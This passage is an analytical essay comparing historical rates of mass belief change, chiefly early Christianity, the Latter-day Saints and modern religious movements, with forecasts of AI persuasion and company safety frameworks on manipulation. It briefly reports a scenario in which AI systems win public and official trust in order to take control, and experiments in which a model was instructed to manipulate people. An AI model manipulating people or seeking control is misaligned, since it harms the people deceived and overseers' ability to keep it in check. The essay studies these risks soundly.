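# How fast mass beliefs have changed in history, and what that implies for forecasts of AI persuasion

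## The forecasts, and how the speed of belief change is measured

Mass belief change is a shift in what a large part of a population believes, professes or does. Examples include the spread of Christianity through the Roman Empire, the rise of communist parties and the swing in public opinion over same-sex marriage. Historians, sociologists of religion and pollsters have studied such shifts for decades, largely separately and in different units. More recently, people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence have taken up the subject, because some of them expect AI systems that converse and advise to change what whole populations believe within years.

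Whether that would be unusual depends on how fast beliefs have changed before. A religion that gains adherents at 40% a decade, the rate the sociologist Rodney Stark estimated for early Christianity, needs about 130 years to grow from a tenth of a population to nine tenths. A forecast of the same change in five years implies a speed 26 times as fast. Comparing the two requires a unit of speed that applies to both early Christianity and AI persuasion, and an exact account of what the forecasters predicted, which is harder to establish.

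### What forecasters have predicted

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a speculative post about what he called persuasion tools. These included software that tests and refines propaganda, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots that developers retrain to argue for a position, and programs that coach a human persuader. He expected the tools to improve gradually and the defences against them to improve too, so the overall shift would be modest. He did not rule out something more extreme, especially if AI took years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

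His case for concern rested on small effects. He argued that a society that gets slightly worse at reasoning together gets worse at solving all its other problems, and he thought that even a message that replicates 10% better than its rivals would matter a good deal. He also thought the balance might tilt towards persuaders because they could learn quickly from millions of conversations, while older propagandists had only slow and noisy signals. But he expected people to use the tools on themselves, to fortify beliefs they already held. In that case, AI persuasion would show up in the historical comparison as slower belief change than before.

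The best-known forecast came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who posted on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which had 3.7 million views, and Lee's (2023) *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* reported it for Fox News the following week. Altman gave no date for either development and did not define "superhuman". The word could describe an AI that out-argues an ordinary person, one that out-argues the best campaigner alive, or one that can talk almost anybody into almost anything, and only the last would clearly be unprecedented.

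Two years later, Altman described a different worry in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an October 2025 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler. He imagined the whole world talking to one model that, without intending to, "subtly convinces you of something". Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. Earlier in the conversation, Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users at 10% of the world and guessed that the figure might be 30% a year later. That guess can be checked against usage figures, but it concerns only reach, the share of a population that meets a persuasive message or conversation at all. It does not predict how those conversations will affect people's beliefs.

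Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, proposed a mechanism, which the shorter remarks lack. Persuasion has normally spread in steps, with someone persuading a few people, who then persuade others. An AI system that talks to millions of people at once skips these steps, and they thought this could change mass opinion over short periods, much as they believed the internet had done. They did not define "short", but their comparison with the internet can be tested using surveys from before and after its arrival.

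*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, gives dates for its events. Its AI systems overtake human experts during 2027, and persuasion is among their skills. In one of its two endings, they gain the trust of officials and the public on the way to taking control. Readers can check the dates for AI capabilities against what happens, but the scenario gives no separate probability or rate for the change in public belief.

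The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, takes the most cautious view. It treats as established that conversations with AI systems change people's views in the laboratory, often at least as much as a non-expert human can. It is much less sure about effects outside the laboratory, where getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, people hear competing views, and mistakes have more serious consequences than in an experiment. AI companies that investigated influence operations run with AI found little sign that many people shared the material, and AI accounts for only about 1% of the posts that social media services flag as misleading. The report allows both for the risk to rise sharply as people come to depend on AI systems and for it to level off, a range that is honest about the uncertainty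 but rules out almost nothing.

The claims in these forecasts that can be checked are about capabilities and reach. None of the forecasts gives the share of a given population that will change its mind on a given question by a given date.

### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies make a different kind of commitment in their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company watches for and what it will do when a model acquires one. A threshold for one of these abilities works as a conditional forecast, because the company considers the ability possible and harmful enough to prepare for. The two companies whose frameworks address persuasion most explicitly have taken different approaches to it.

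The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, counted persuasion among its tracked risks. Its highest risk level, "Critical", described a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, the boldest description of AI persuasion in any of these documents. In April 2025 the company removed the category because, it said, persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would instead address persuasion through its rules for how its models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that much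 of the response to persuasion has to come from society at large, but argued that OpenAI should still track it.

OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. The document lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and includes in it coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It sets out three tiers of ability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing before it. This makes some sense, because a pre-release test can measure how convincing a model is, but the effect on a population also depends on how many people use it and for what. However, it means OpenAI has no stated level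 of persuasiveness at which it would hold a model back. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again in August 2026, but because of a model's skill at cyberattacks, not persuasion.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", where this could reasonably result in severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept the level in April 2026 and introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*,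 called the threshold exploratory. DeepMind's definition is closer to the subject of mass belief than anything OpenAI now publishes, but it does not quantify "substantially".

### Four things people call belief change

One difficulty is that "belief" covers several things, which change at different speeds. DeepMind's definition includes both beliefs and behaviours, OpenAI's old threshold was based on action, and Altman's post doesn't specify beliefs or actions.

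**Private belief** is what a person thinks is true when nobody is watching. This is what most people mean by "belief", but nobody can observe it directly. Researchers get closer to it by asking questions anonymously, or by paying people for correct answers so that saying something they do not believe costs them money.

**Stated opinion** is what a person says when asked. Burtell and Woodside use a related distinction, made in 1953 by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, between an opinion, the answer someone usually gives to a particular question, and an attitude, the inclination to approach or avoid a person or thing. Burtell and Woodside think changes in attitude are more dangerous because attitudes are closer to what people do. Polls and most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these experiments generally compare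 how strongly people say they agree with a statement before and after they read a text or talk to a model.

**Membership** is belonging to a church, party or movement. Most historical evidence on religion is about membership, since priests and officials counted baptisms, taxpayers and congregations. An adherent, in this sense, is someone others count as belonging, whatever that person privately believes.

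**Behaviour** is what people do: fasting, voting, marrying outside the faith, choosing one product over another. King describes nine studies, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google DeepMind instructed a model to manipulate people and then looked at what they did as well as what they thought. The tests included simulated investments and choices of dietary supplements. The model had the least success on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another. King adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

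These four do not always change together, and private belief can change before or after public behaviour. When a king accepts baptism and his subjects follow, membership changes in a season, but private belief may take generations. Under a repressive government, people may privately abandon the official creed while still professing it, which social scientists call preference falsification. When the fear lifts, stated opinion can shift so quickly that it looks like very rapid persuasion, although few people changed their minds that week. Similarly, someone who leaves an AI conversation ten points more favourable to a policy may never vote differently because of it. Hovland's group had already warned that a person can appear persuaded and show no lasting change in conduct.

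The historical cases mostly record membership over decades, while the AI experiments mostly record stated opinion over minutes or weeks. Opinions could therefore move quickly even if membership has historically changed slowly, and people whose opinions shift quickly in an experiment may not go on to join, pay, march or convert.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. The past cases they choose as comparable are called the reference class. For example, someone estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take can start with how long their neighbours' renovations took, before considering the details of their own.

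A forecast of how fast mass beliefs will change depends heavily on the reference class chosen. New religions, revolutions, shifts in survey answers and advertising campaigns could all serve, and their speeds differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Even within one class, how often movements succeed is a separate question from how fast the successful ones grew. Early Christianity can help answer only the second question, because it is famous for having succeeded. Thousands of sects and parties that stayed small, or died with their founders, left few records. A forecaster who collects only famous cases will therefore estimate fairly well how quickly a successful belief spreads, but will overestimate how likely any given belief is to spread.

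Another objection is that AI belongs to no existing reference class, since no missionary could talk privately with a hundred million people on the same evening. Whether machines could surpass history's best persuaders is also unresolved. Even so, forecasters can use the base rate to estimate how much difference AI's new abilities would have to make for a forecast to come true, and then debate whether that is plausible.

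### The arithmetic of speed

Historians of religion often quote a growth rate per decade, the percentage increase in adherents over ten years. If that rate is g, written as a fraction, the yearly rate is (1 + g)^(1/10) − 1 and the doubling time is 10 × ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 40% a decade, a group grows 3.4% a year and doubles about every 21 years, so a thousand people become roughly 29,000 in a century.

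Growth like this cannot go on, because the movement runs out of people to recruit. A group that already holds 10% of the population and keeps growing at 3.4% a year would pass 100% in under 70 years. The logistic curve, which is S-shaped, repairs this. If p is the share of people who hold the belief, then

dp/dt = r p (1 − p)

where r is the logistic rate per year. The product p(1 − p) is proportional to how often a believer meets a non-believer when people mix at random. It is small at the beginning, when there are few believers to do the persuading, and small again at the end, when few people remain to be persuaded. The share rises fastest at one half, by r/4 a year.

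Dividing both sides by p(1 − p) and integrating gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = rt + constant. The left-hand side is the logit of p, and it rises along a straight line. Two measurements of the share are therefore enough to find the rate:

r = [logit(p2) − logit(p1)] / years

The logit of 10% is −2.197 and the logit of 90% is +2.197, so a belief takes 4.39 / r years to go from 10% to 90%. While a belief is rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and the number of adherents grows at almost exactly the rate r, so growth of 40% per decade means r = ln(1.40) / 10 = 0.0336. Dividing 4.39 by 0.0336 gives the 130 years. The table applies the same conversion to other speeds.

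| Size after ten years, while still rare | Logistic rate r | Doubling time, while still rare | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.0095 | 73 years | 461 |
| 1.4 times | 0.034 | 21 years | 131 |
| 2 times | 0.069 | 10 years | 63 |
| 9 times | 0.22 | 3.2 years | 20 |
| 81 times | 0.44 | 1.6 years | 10 |
| 6,561 times | 0.88 | 9.5 months | 5 |

The logistic rate r is better than percentage points for comparing the spread of a small sect with that of a national majority. Suppose one belief goes from 2% to 3% of a population in ten years and another goes from 40% to 50%. The first gains one point and the second gains ten, but r is about 0.04 per year for both, so they are spreading at about the same speed from different places on the logistic curve.

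Kokotajlo's 10% would have little effect if it raised r itself, but a large one if it raised recruitment in a movement that gains barely more members than it loses. Raising r by a tenth, from 0.0336 to 0.0370, cuts the time to go from 10% to 90% by 12 years, from 131 to 119, which few people alive would notice. A movement that recruits a tenth of its own size each year and loses 8% grows at 2%. If it recruits 10% more people, so 11% of its size instead of 10%, it grows at 3%, and its doubling time falls from 35 years to 23.

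Estimates of r can mislead in several ways. If the population is growing, growth in the number of adherents overstates growth in their share. With population growth of 1% a year, 40% more adherents per decade gives an r of about 0.024, and the 130 years become 185. The curve also assumes that everyone is eventually open to the belief, which is false for most religions and parties. Short intervals also produce unreliable rates. Two polls of 1,000 people each, taken ten years apart with shares near one half, estimate r to within about 0.018 either way. If the polls are only one year apart, the margin is 0.18, so even a movement on course to go from 10% to 90% in 25 years could be indistinguishable from sampling error. Forecasts about "the next few years" will therefore be hard to confirm or refute on this evidence alone unless the change is very large.

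The results of AI persuasion experiments are also hard to convert into r, because r is calculated from the share of people who hold a belief. Researchers usually report a percentage-point effect, which is the difference in average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who were exposed to the persuasion and a control group. If the average rises from 50 to 60, everyone may have moved up ten points, or one person in ten may have gone from total rejection to total acceptance while nobody else changed. Finding the share requires counting the people on each side of a cutoff.

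The logistic curve also assumes that belief spreads step by step, which Burtell and Woodside expect AI to bypass. If a system reaches everyone directly and each year converts a fixed fraction a of those who remain unconvinced, the equation becomes dp/dt = a(1 − p). The share of believers, p, then climbs fastest on the first day and flattens afterward, and going from 10% to 90% takes 2.20 / a years. Fitting a logistic rate to this process at any moment would give r = a / p. If a is 0.02, r is 2 when 1% of people hold the belief and 0.04 when half do. A belief that AI systems broadcast could therefore look at first like the fastest conversion in history and still need more than a century to go from 10% to 90%.

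## Religions that spread from person to person

Before Constantine adopted Christianity in 312, no Roman emperor promoted it, and several persecuted its followers. Its first three centuries are therefore the best-known example of a belief spreading through a large population without help from a state. Rodney Stark estimated that the number of Christians grew by 40% a decade, but he calculated this from two assumed numbers because nobody in antiquity counted Christians.

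### From a thousand believers to six million

In the opening chapter of *The Rise of Christianity*, Stark (1996) asked how fast Christianity must have grown, at a minimum, to become as large as it did in the time available. Historians since Eusebius, a bishop in Constantine's time, had assumed that crowds converted at once. The Acts of the Apostles describes such scenes and gives a figure of 5,000 believers soon after the Crucifixion. Stark pointed out that Jerusalem probably had no more than 20,000 inhabitants, and that ancient writers used large numbers for effect. Modern figures can be just as inaccurate. In 1984 a Toronto magazine reported 10,000 Hare Krishna members in the city, but three researchers checked and found 80.

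He therefore assumed a cautious 1,000 Christians in AD 40. For the other end he had the theologian Origen, who admitted in the mid-third century that Christians were "just a few" of the population, and modern estimates, most of which are for about the year 300. Stark took roughly 6 million, a tenth of an empire of 60 million people. The two dates are 26 decades apart, so the growth factor per decade is

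(6,000,000 / 1,000)^(1/26) = 1.397

or about 40%. Liberal Pastor's *The Growth of Christianity* (2006) quotes the projection that follows: 7,530 Christians in 100, 217,795 in 200 and 6,299,832 in 300. The precision comes entirely from the formula.

At this rate, every ten Christians need to add four more in ten years. The New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman considers this calculation the most valuable part of a book that specialists otherwise received badly because it used ancient sources uncritically. In *The Rate of Christian Growth*, Ehrman explains that most scholars had thought only miracles or mass rallies could turn a handful of people into 6 million, but growth at this rate requires neither. Mass conversions could still have happened, since a few years of very high growth and many years of low growth could produce the same average. Ehrman expects that the real rate varied a good deal.

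Ehrman also questions the starting number, because the gospels mention only the eleven remaining disciples and a group of women as believers right after Jesus's death. He starts with about 20 people around AD 30 and ends with 6 million in 312, which requires average growth of 56% a decade. Starting with 40 people lowers the figure to just under 53%, and also ending with 5 million instead of 6 million lowers it to just under 52%.

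The rate changes so little because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers. A tenfold error in one endpoint shifts the yearly rate by only ln 10 / 260, or about 0.009. The table shows the results for several assumptions, all with a population of 60 million. The last column is the logistic rate r.

| Christians at the start | Christians at the end | Growth per decade | r per year |
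|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in AD 40 (Stark) | 6 million in 300 | 40% | 0.034 |
| 1,000 in AD 40 | 3 million in 300 | 36% | 0.031 |
| 1,000 in AD 40 | 9 million in 300 | 42% | 0.036 |
| 10,000 in AD 40 | 6 million in 300 | 28% | 0.025 |
| 100 in AD 40 | 6 million in 300 | 53% | 0.043 |
| 20 in AD 30 (Ehrman) | 6 million in 312 | 56% | 0.045 |

The growth rate r stays between 0.025 and 0.045 per year even when the starting number of believers varies by a factor of a hundred. At those rates, a belief takes between 97 and 176 years to spread from 10% to 90% of a population. Whether Stark or Ehrman is right therefore hardly matters for judging forecasts of change within a few years.

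The starting number matters much more for the early history. If Christianity had begun with 20 people in AD 30 and grown at a constant 56% a decade, there would have been only about 460 Christians in AD 100, against more than 7,000 on Stark's curve. That is hard to reconcile with the Roman historian Tacitus, who wrote that Nero convicted a great many Christians in the city of Rome alone in AD 64. If 20 is the right starting number, growth must have been much faster than average in the first decades and slower than average later. Going from 20 people to Stark's 1,000 in AD 40 means growing fiftyfold in a decade, an r of 0.39. Very small movements can grow this fast, since one energetic convert may double the membership.

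The Cambridge historian Keith Hopkins checked that Stark's figures were plausible and used them in a 1998 article, *Christian Number and Its Implications*, to examine what such small numbers meant for the church. He preferred to state the growth rate as 3.4% a year. Ehrman's *How Significant Was Early Christianity* gives the projection as 7,400 Christians in AD 100 (about 0.01% of the empire), 210,000 in 200 (0.35%), and more than a million by 250. Sim (2005), in *How many Jews became Christians in the first century?*, cites Hopkins for the view that the first-century movement was tiny, and argues that scholars tend to exaggerate its size because they concentrate on the New Testament.

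Hopkins counted as Christian anyone who considered themselves a follower of Jesus, including members of sects that later bishops condemned. A stricter definition would lower every number on the curve, but if it excluded the same proportion at every date, the growth rate would be the same.

On these figures, one person in 285 in the Roman Empire was Christian in the year 200, after 160 years of growth at the same rate that produced a majority in the fourth century. A small early following is therefore little evidence of whether a belief will eventually spread. Stark's formula gives 34 million Christians in 350, which Psephizo, a blog on theology, reports as his date for a Christian majority. By 367 the formula gives more Christians than people. The logistic curve, with the same r of 0.034, reaches half the population in about 365.

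### Names on papyri and men in office

Evidence that could test the curve comes mainly from Egypt, where the dry climate preserved contracts, tax lists and letters on papyrus. In 1982 the papyrologist Roger Bagnall used the names in dated documents to estimate how many people were Christian, counting the names of saints, names with a theological meaning and names taken from Christian emperors. Many Christians had ordinary Egyptian or Greek names, so he used documents from the sixth to eighth centuries to work out how many Christians the count would miss.

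Evangelical Textual Criticism's *Christianization of Egypt* (2009) lists his estimates: 2.4% in 274, 13.5% in 275, 10.5% in 278, 18% in both 310 and 313, 50% in 318 and 78% in 353. Jumps like the one from 274 to 275 come from small batches of documents rather than real growth, and they make r depend heavily on the starting year. Measured to 353, r is 0.063 if the series starts in 274, 0.040 if it starts in 275 and 0.045 if it starts in 278.

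The historian Ewa Wipszycka objected that Bagnall was too ready to treat certain names as Christian, and that naming habits from the sixth century and later are a poor guide to the third. These objections are serious for the level of the curve but matter less for its slope. If Bagnall overcounted Christians by half throughout, the small early shares would all be too high in the same proportion, and r would barely change. Similarly, there is a delay between conversion and naming, because an adult's name records what the parents chose decades earlier, but a constant delay shifts the curve in time without making it steeper. Errors that change over time matter more. Parents may have avoided Christian names during and after the persecutions, and early Christians probably lived mostly in the larger towns. Both would make the third-century figures too low and the later rise too steep.

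A larger count has since smoothed out the jumps. In *How Christian was Fourth Century Egypt?*, Depauw and Clarysse (2013) applied an adapted version of the method to every personal name in fourth-century documentary papyri and ostraca (pottery pieces used for writing). They found that 20–30% of people were Christian around 313 and a majority around 350. These estimates imply an r between 0.023 and 0.037, which includes Stark's 0.034. Their curve resembles the one from Bagnall's data after his 1987 correction to the date of a document.

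Like all name counts, their method still shows affiliation at most. Frankfurter (2014) raised this objection in a reply to them, *Onomastic Statistics and the Christianization of Egypt*, noting that the Christianity in the Egyptian sources is often ambiguous. Magical texts support his objection. Dosoo's *Magical Names* describes a 2012 study by Walter Shandruk of 70 amulets, curses and love spells that name the people they were for. Shandruk estimated that Christians were 64% of these people by the fourth to fifth century and 83% by the fifth to sixth. Before the changeover, Christians had used both Christian and non-Christian spells. The papyri therefore measure something like membership, and private belief may have changed on a different schedule.

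Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, tested Stark's curve. He modeled conversion as an autocatalytic reaction, a chemical reaction whose product speeds it up, with existing converts making new ones. This gives the logistic equation. In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Turchin reports that he fitted the model to Bagnall's Egyptian data and got a curve very close to Stark's. Stark had made his estimate before a colleague told him about Bagnall's work, so Turchin counts the agreement as a successful prediction.

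Two years after writing this up, Turchin came across a 1978 dissertation by the German historian R. von Haehling, which lists the pagans and Christians who held high office between 324 and 455. When he plotted von Haehling's figures on his published graph, they lay close to the continuation of the curve. Because he had not used these figures to draw the curve, this was a stricter test than fitting a curve to data he already had.

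The later data points are a less demanding test of Stark's growth rate than they seem, because they could only rule out rates far from his. If the empire was 10% Christian in 300, Christians would become a majority in 388 with an r of 0.025, in 365 with an r of 0.034, and in 349 with an r of 0.045. Anybody who knew that the empire was largely pagan in 300 and largely Christian by the early fifth century could have drawn a similar curve.

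The Egyptian data do little to narrow the range. Turchin describes them as covering the years before 300, and the only such dates on the list above are 274, 275 and 278. Three points within four years, ranging from 2.4% to 13.5%, show roughly how high the curve was in the 270s but almost nothing about its slope. The slope has to come from the assumption that there were very few Christians in the first century. This assumption is surely correct, but Stark made it too, so the test is less independent of his estimate than it appears.

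The list of office-holders has problems too. Barnes (1995), in *Statistics and the Conversion of the Roman Aristocracy*, disputes how von Haehling counted and classified them. Von Haehling thought the names of 70% of the governors of Asia and 56% of those of Achaea, in Greece, had survived. Barnes puts the figures below 40% and below 30%. He also argues that the aristocracy converted significantly earlier than most historians had assumed. If so, senators converted earlier than the curve predicted.

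Senators may not tell us much about farmers, because they served Christian emperors who had favours to give. Ehrman, however, doubts that religion affected senior appointments even after Constantine, and thinks pagans and Christians simply worked together. State support also complicates any test that uses the fourth century, as the blogger Razib Khan (2011) points out in *Sunday Stuff*. Emperors favoured the church from about 320 and suppressed its rivals from about 390, so the steepest part of the curve coincides with official backing. A smooth curve through both periods could mean that emperors made little difference, as Stark suspected, or that their support offset a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. The data are too sparse to tell which, and they give the best evidence for r only up to about 313.

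### Friends, relatives and households

Stark's explanation for steady growth came from fieldwork with the first American missionaries of the Unification Church, a Korean movement whose members outsiders call Moonies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the first missionary, Young Oon Kim, arrived in 1959 and converted her landlady, then two of the landlady's friends, then the friends' husbands and some of the husbands' workmates. By the time Stark arrived, the group had never managed to recruit a stranger.

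Stark concluded that people join when their attachments to members outweigh their attachments to everyone else. Converts usually credited the beauty of the teachings, but Stark had known them before they joined, when most of them found their new friends' beliefs odd. One had been puzzled that such nice people could get so excited about "some guy in Korea". In Stark's account, the relationship comes before the belief, so interviews with converts can mislead researchers about what persuaded them.

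The reviewer noticed that the theory has a flaw if taken literally. If people convert only when most of their friends are members, the second convert must have had almost no friends besides the first, and so had nobody to pass the religion on to. A better version is that a person's chance of converting rises with the proportion of their friends who belong. If friendships are spread evenly across a population, that proportion is on average p, the share of believers, and the number of people who convert each year is proportional to p(1 − p). Stark's observations of a few dozen people therefore give a reason to expect the logistic curve.

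Friendships cluster, however, so a sect that has converted one circle of friends can run out of recruits while people outside it have never met a member. Its growth then depends on members who also belong to another circle. Stark thought that the Jewish communities around the Mediterranean, with the sympathetic gentiles who attended their synagogues, gave the early church these links and many of its converts. Sim disagrees. He estimates that the movement probably never had more than 1,000 Jewish members at any time in the first century, and that the church was mostly gentile by the end of the century. If he is right, the links must have been mainly among gentiles.

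The most striking evidence for the role of personal ties in conversion comes from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church). According to church figures used by Stark, about one in a thousand door-to-door calls by missionaries led to a conversion, compared with half of the cases in which the missionary first met the person at the home of a Mormon friend or relative. The difference overstates the effect of friendship, because people who agree to meet missionaries at a friend's house are probably already interested. Even so, this selection effect would have to be extraordinarily strong to explain a ratio of 500 to one.

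The evidence that family ties spread religion is weaker for antiquity. Stark argued that Christian women often married pagans and converted them. The historian Michele Salzman found few mixed marriages, and few wives who converted their husbands, in a database of about 400 fourth-century Roman aristocrats. Her sample is small and comes from one class, but it is more systematic than the anecdotes that support Stark's claim. Some household conversions may also have involved little persuasion. When the head of a Roman household became a Christian, slaves and dependants might follow without being consulted, and they would still count as adherents.

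Turchin thought that newspapers, television and blogs had not much changed how religions spread, because people take up a religion through close relationships, though he added that he might be wrong. An AI system that talks to someone every day does not fit this theory neatly. It may be more like a friend than a broadcast, but it cannot introduce its user to a congregation of other friends, which Stark saw as a large part of what drew people in.

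### The Latter-day Saints since 1830

Stark defended 40% a decade as a realistic rate by comparing it with the Latter-day Saints. Their church has published membership totals since its foundation in 1830, so its growth is much better documented than that of early Christianity. From 1880 to 1980 membership rose from about 134,000 to 4.6 million, which is 43% a decade. (Ehrman gives 43% as the rate that Stark thought the early Christians needed, but 1,000 to 6 million in 260 years requires only 40%.)

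The Christian and Mormon growth rates differ more once population growth is taken into account. The Roman population was roughly constant, while the American population more than quadrupled between 1880 and 1980. Even if every Mormon had lived in the United States, their share of its population would have grown at about 0.020 a year, against 0.034 for the Christian share of the empire. By this measure, Christianity spread about two thirds faster than Mormonism, the movement Stark used to show that Christian growth was ordinary.

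The table shows the whole record, using the church's own totals. Because the church now recruits worldwide, r here is the growth rate of its share of the world population.

| Period | Members at start and end | Size after ten years | r per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830–1850 | 280 to 52,000 | 13.6 times | 0.26 |
| 1850–1900 | 52,000 to 284,000 | 1.40 times | 0.029 |
| 1900–1950 | 284,000 to 1.1 million | 1.31 times | 0.019 |
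| 1950–1980 | 1.1 million to 4.6 million | 1.61 times | 0.028 |
| 1980–2000 | 4.6 million to 11.1 million | 1.54 times | 0.027 |
| 2000–2020 | 11.1 million to 16.7 million | 1.23 times | 0.008 |
| 2020–2024 | 16.7 million to 17.5 million | 1.13 times | 0.004 |

Mormon growth has slowed, although Turchin wrote in an undated reply to a reader that it had been exponential since the beginning and showed no sign of slowing. In 1984 Stark projected that the church would have 265 million members by 2080 if it grew by 50% a decade, and more than 60 million if it grew by 30%. At its 2020–2024 growth rate, it would have about 35 million by then.

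The church baptised about 331,000 converts in 1990, when it had 7.8 million members, and about 309,000 in 2024, when it had 17.5 million, so annual converts per hundred members fell from 4.2 to 1.8. In the simple model, each member keeps recruiting at the same rate until a large part of the population has joined, but this church's rate fell when only 0.2% of the world's people were members. Either most of the world's population is not open to its message, or members have become less active in recruiting, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

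In 2024 the church added about 92,000 children to its rolls and lost about 146,000 people to deaths, resignations and other removals, so without converts its membership would have fallen by about 0.3%. Children must have contributed far more to growth in the nineteenth century, when families were large. Much of the growth in the middle rows of the table that looks like persuasion came from children born to families who already belonged.

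Higher birth rates may also explain part of early Christianity's growth, because Christians rejected abortion and the killing of unwanted infants. At Stark's rate of 40% a decade, the number of Christians would grow 2.7-fold in a 30-year generation. As the Astral Codex Ten review notes, the Roman population did not shrink, so pagans must have had about enough children to replace themselves, which meant four to six births per woman because so many children died. Christian women would have needed 11 to 16 births each to match Stark's rate without conversion. If Christian couples had 50% more surviving children than their neighbours, which is a generous assumption, births would account for about 40% of the growth and conversion for the other 60%.

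Official totals also include many people who no longer consider themselves members. In 2010 the church reported about 1.1 million members in Brazil, but only about 227,000 Brazilians told the census that they belonged to it. Growth in baptisms therefore overstates growth in the number of people who would call themselves Latter-day Saints, probably by more over time as lapsed members accumulate.

### Faster modern cases

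Brazil's census provides a better measurement of a faster movement, because it records the religion people report instead of relying on churches. Evangelical Protestants, most of them in Pentecostal churches that emphasise healing and speaking in tongues, were 6.6% of the population in 1980, 9% in 1991, 15.4% in 2000 and about 22% in 2010. From 1991 to 2010, r was 0.055, about 60% higher than for Stark's Christians. It reached 0.068 in the 1990s, but even at that pace a belief would take 65 years to go from 10% to 90%. Growth then slowed. The 2022 census found 26.9%, so r had fallen to about 0.02 since 2010. Pentecostal growth in Brazil relied heavily on neighbours and relatives, but the churches also used radio and television, so the case does not isolate the effect of personal ties as cleanly as Stark's fieldwork does.

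Soka Gakkai, a Japanese Buddhist lay movement, grew far faster. When Josei Toda became its president in 1951, it had about 3,000 households, and he promised to convert 750,000 before he died. The movement announced in December 1957 that it had reached the target. These figures give an r of about 0.8, close to the 0.88 required by a forecast of going from 10% to 90% in five years. Members brought relatives, neighbours and workmates to discussion meetings in one another's homes and pressed them hard to join. Many recruits had recently moved to the cities and left their old ties behind, and Stark's theory would predict that such people convert most quickly.

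But even by its own figures, the movement had only about 4% of Japanese households in 1957. In 1970 it claimed 7.5 million households, about a quarter of the country's total, so r was about 0.17 between the two dates. In the 2000s it claimed 8.27 million, but the number of households in Japan had grown faster, and its share had fallen to about a sixth.

These counts also include households that had ever received the movement's scroll, a sacred object that members worship at home, without subtracting most of those who later drifted away. The scholar of religion Levi McLaughlin estimates that roughly 2 or 3% of the population identify with Soka Gakkai. If that was already true in 1970, r from 1951 to 1970 was about 0.26, about the same as for the early Mormons. The movement grew quickly after the war, but it started with a few thousand families, and the boom lasted only a few years and ended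 long before a majority of the country had joined.

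## Conversion under conquest, rulers and missions

Unlike missionaries, rulers can tax people who refuse a religion, reserve good jobs for those who accept it, close rival temples or order a whole people to accept baptism. In the largest cases, religions backed by such power did not spread much faster than those without it. Arab armies conquered Iran in under twenty years, but nearly two centuries later most Iranians were still not Muslim. Islam spread more slowly there with a state behind it than Christianity had under emperors who persecuted Christians. On some Pacific islands, however, most people changed religion within a few years of the missionaries' arrival.

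### The Roman Empire after Constantine

Stark estimates that about a tenth of Constantine's subjects were Christian when he adopted the religion in 312. By 400 Christians were a majority, but historians do not know how large a majority. From 312 to 400, r was about 0.025 if just over half the empire was Christian by the end, and 0.050 if nine tenths was. Stark's 0.034 for the earlier period is between these, so imperial support may have sped up conversion by half, or not at all.

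Constantine mostly encouraged conversion with rewards. He paid for large churches, excused clergy from expensive civic duties, and gave city status to Maiuma, the port of Gaza, after its people converted together. Later emperors used compulsion. Constantine's sons banned sacrifices, Theodosius banned all pagan worship in 391 and 392, and in the sixth century Justinian ordered the remaining pagans to accept baptism or lose their property. On Stark's curve, about 70% of the empire was already Christian when Theodosius issued his bans.

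Historians have disagreed about how much this pressure mattered. Edward Gibbon argued in 1776 that emperors had imposed Christianity from above, and most historians followed him for two hundred years. He relied almost entirely on Christian writers, who believed God had already won in heaven and had little reason to say much about how many pagans were left. Many specialists have since concluded from papyri, inscriptions and excavations that Christianity was well established before Constantine, that paganism outlived the fourth century, and that the laws had little effect before Justinian. Emperors kept repeating the ban on sacrifice, which suggests that people were not obeying it.

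Rulers' support could still have encouraged conversion where enforcement was weak. A farmer who never met an official could notice that the new church had money and that his landlord attended it. Force probably did little to create the Christian majority but more to wear down the remaining non-Christian minority. The effect of money and favour is harder to judge, because they arrived when the Christian share of the population was rising fastest.

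### Dating conversions to Islam from family trees

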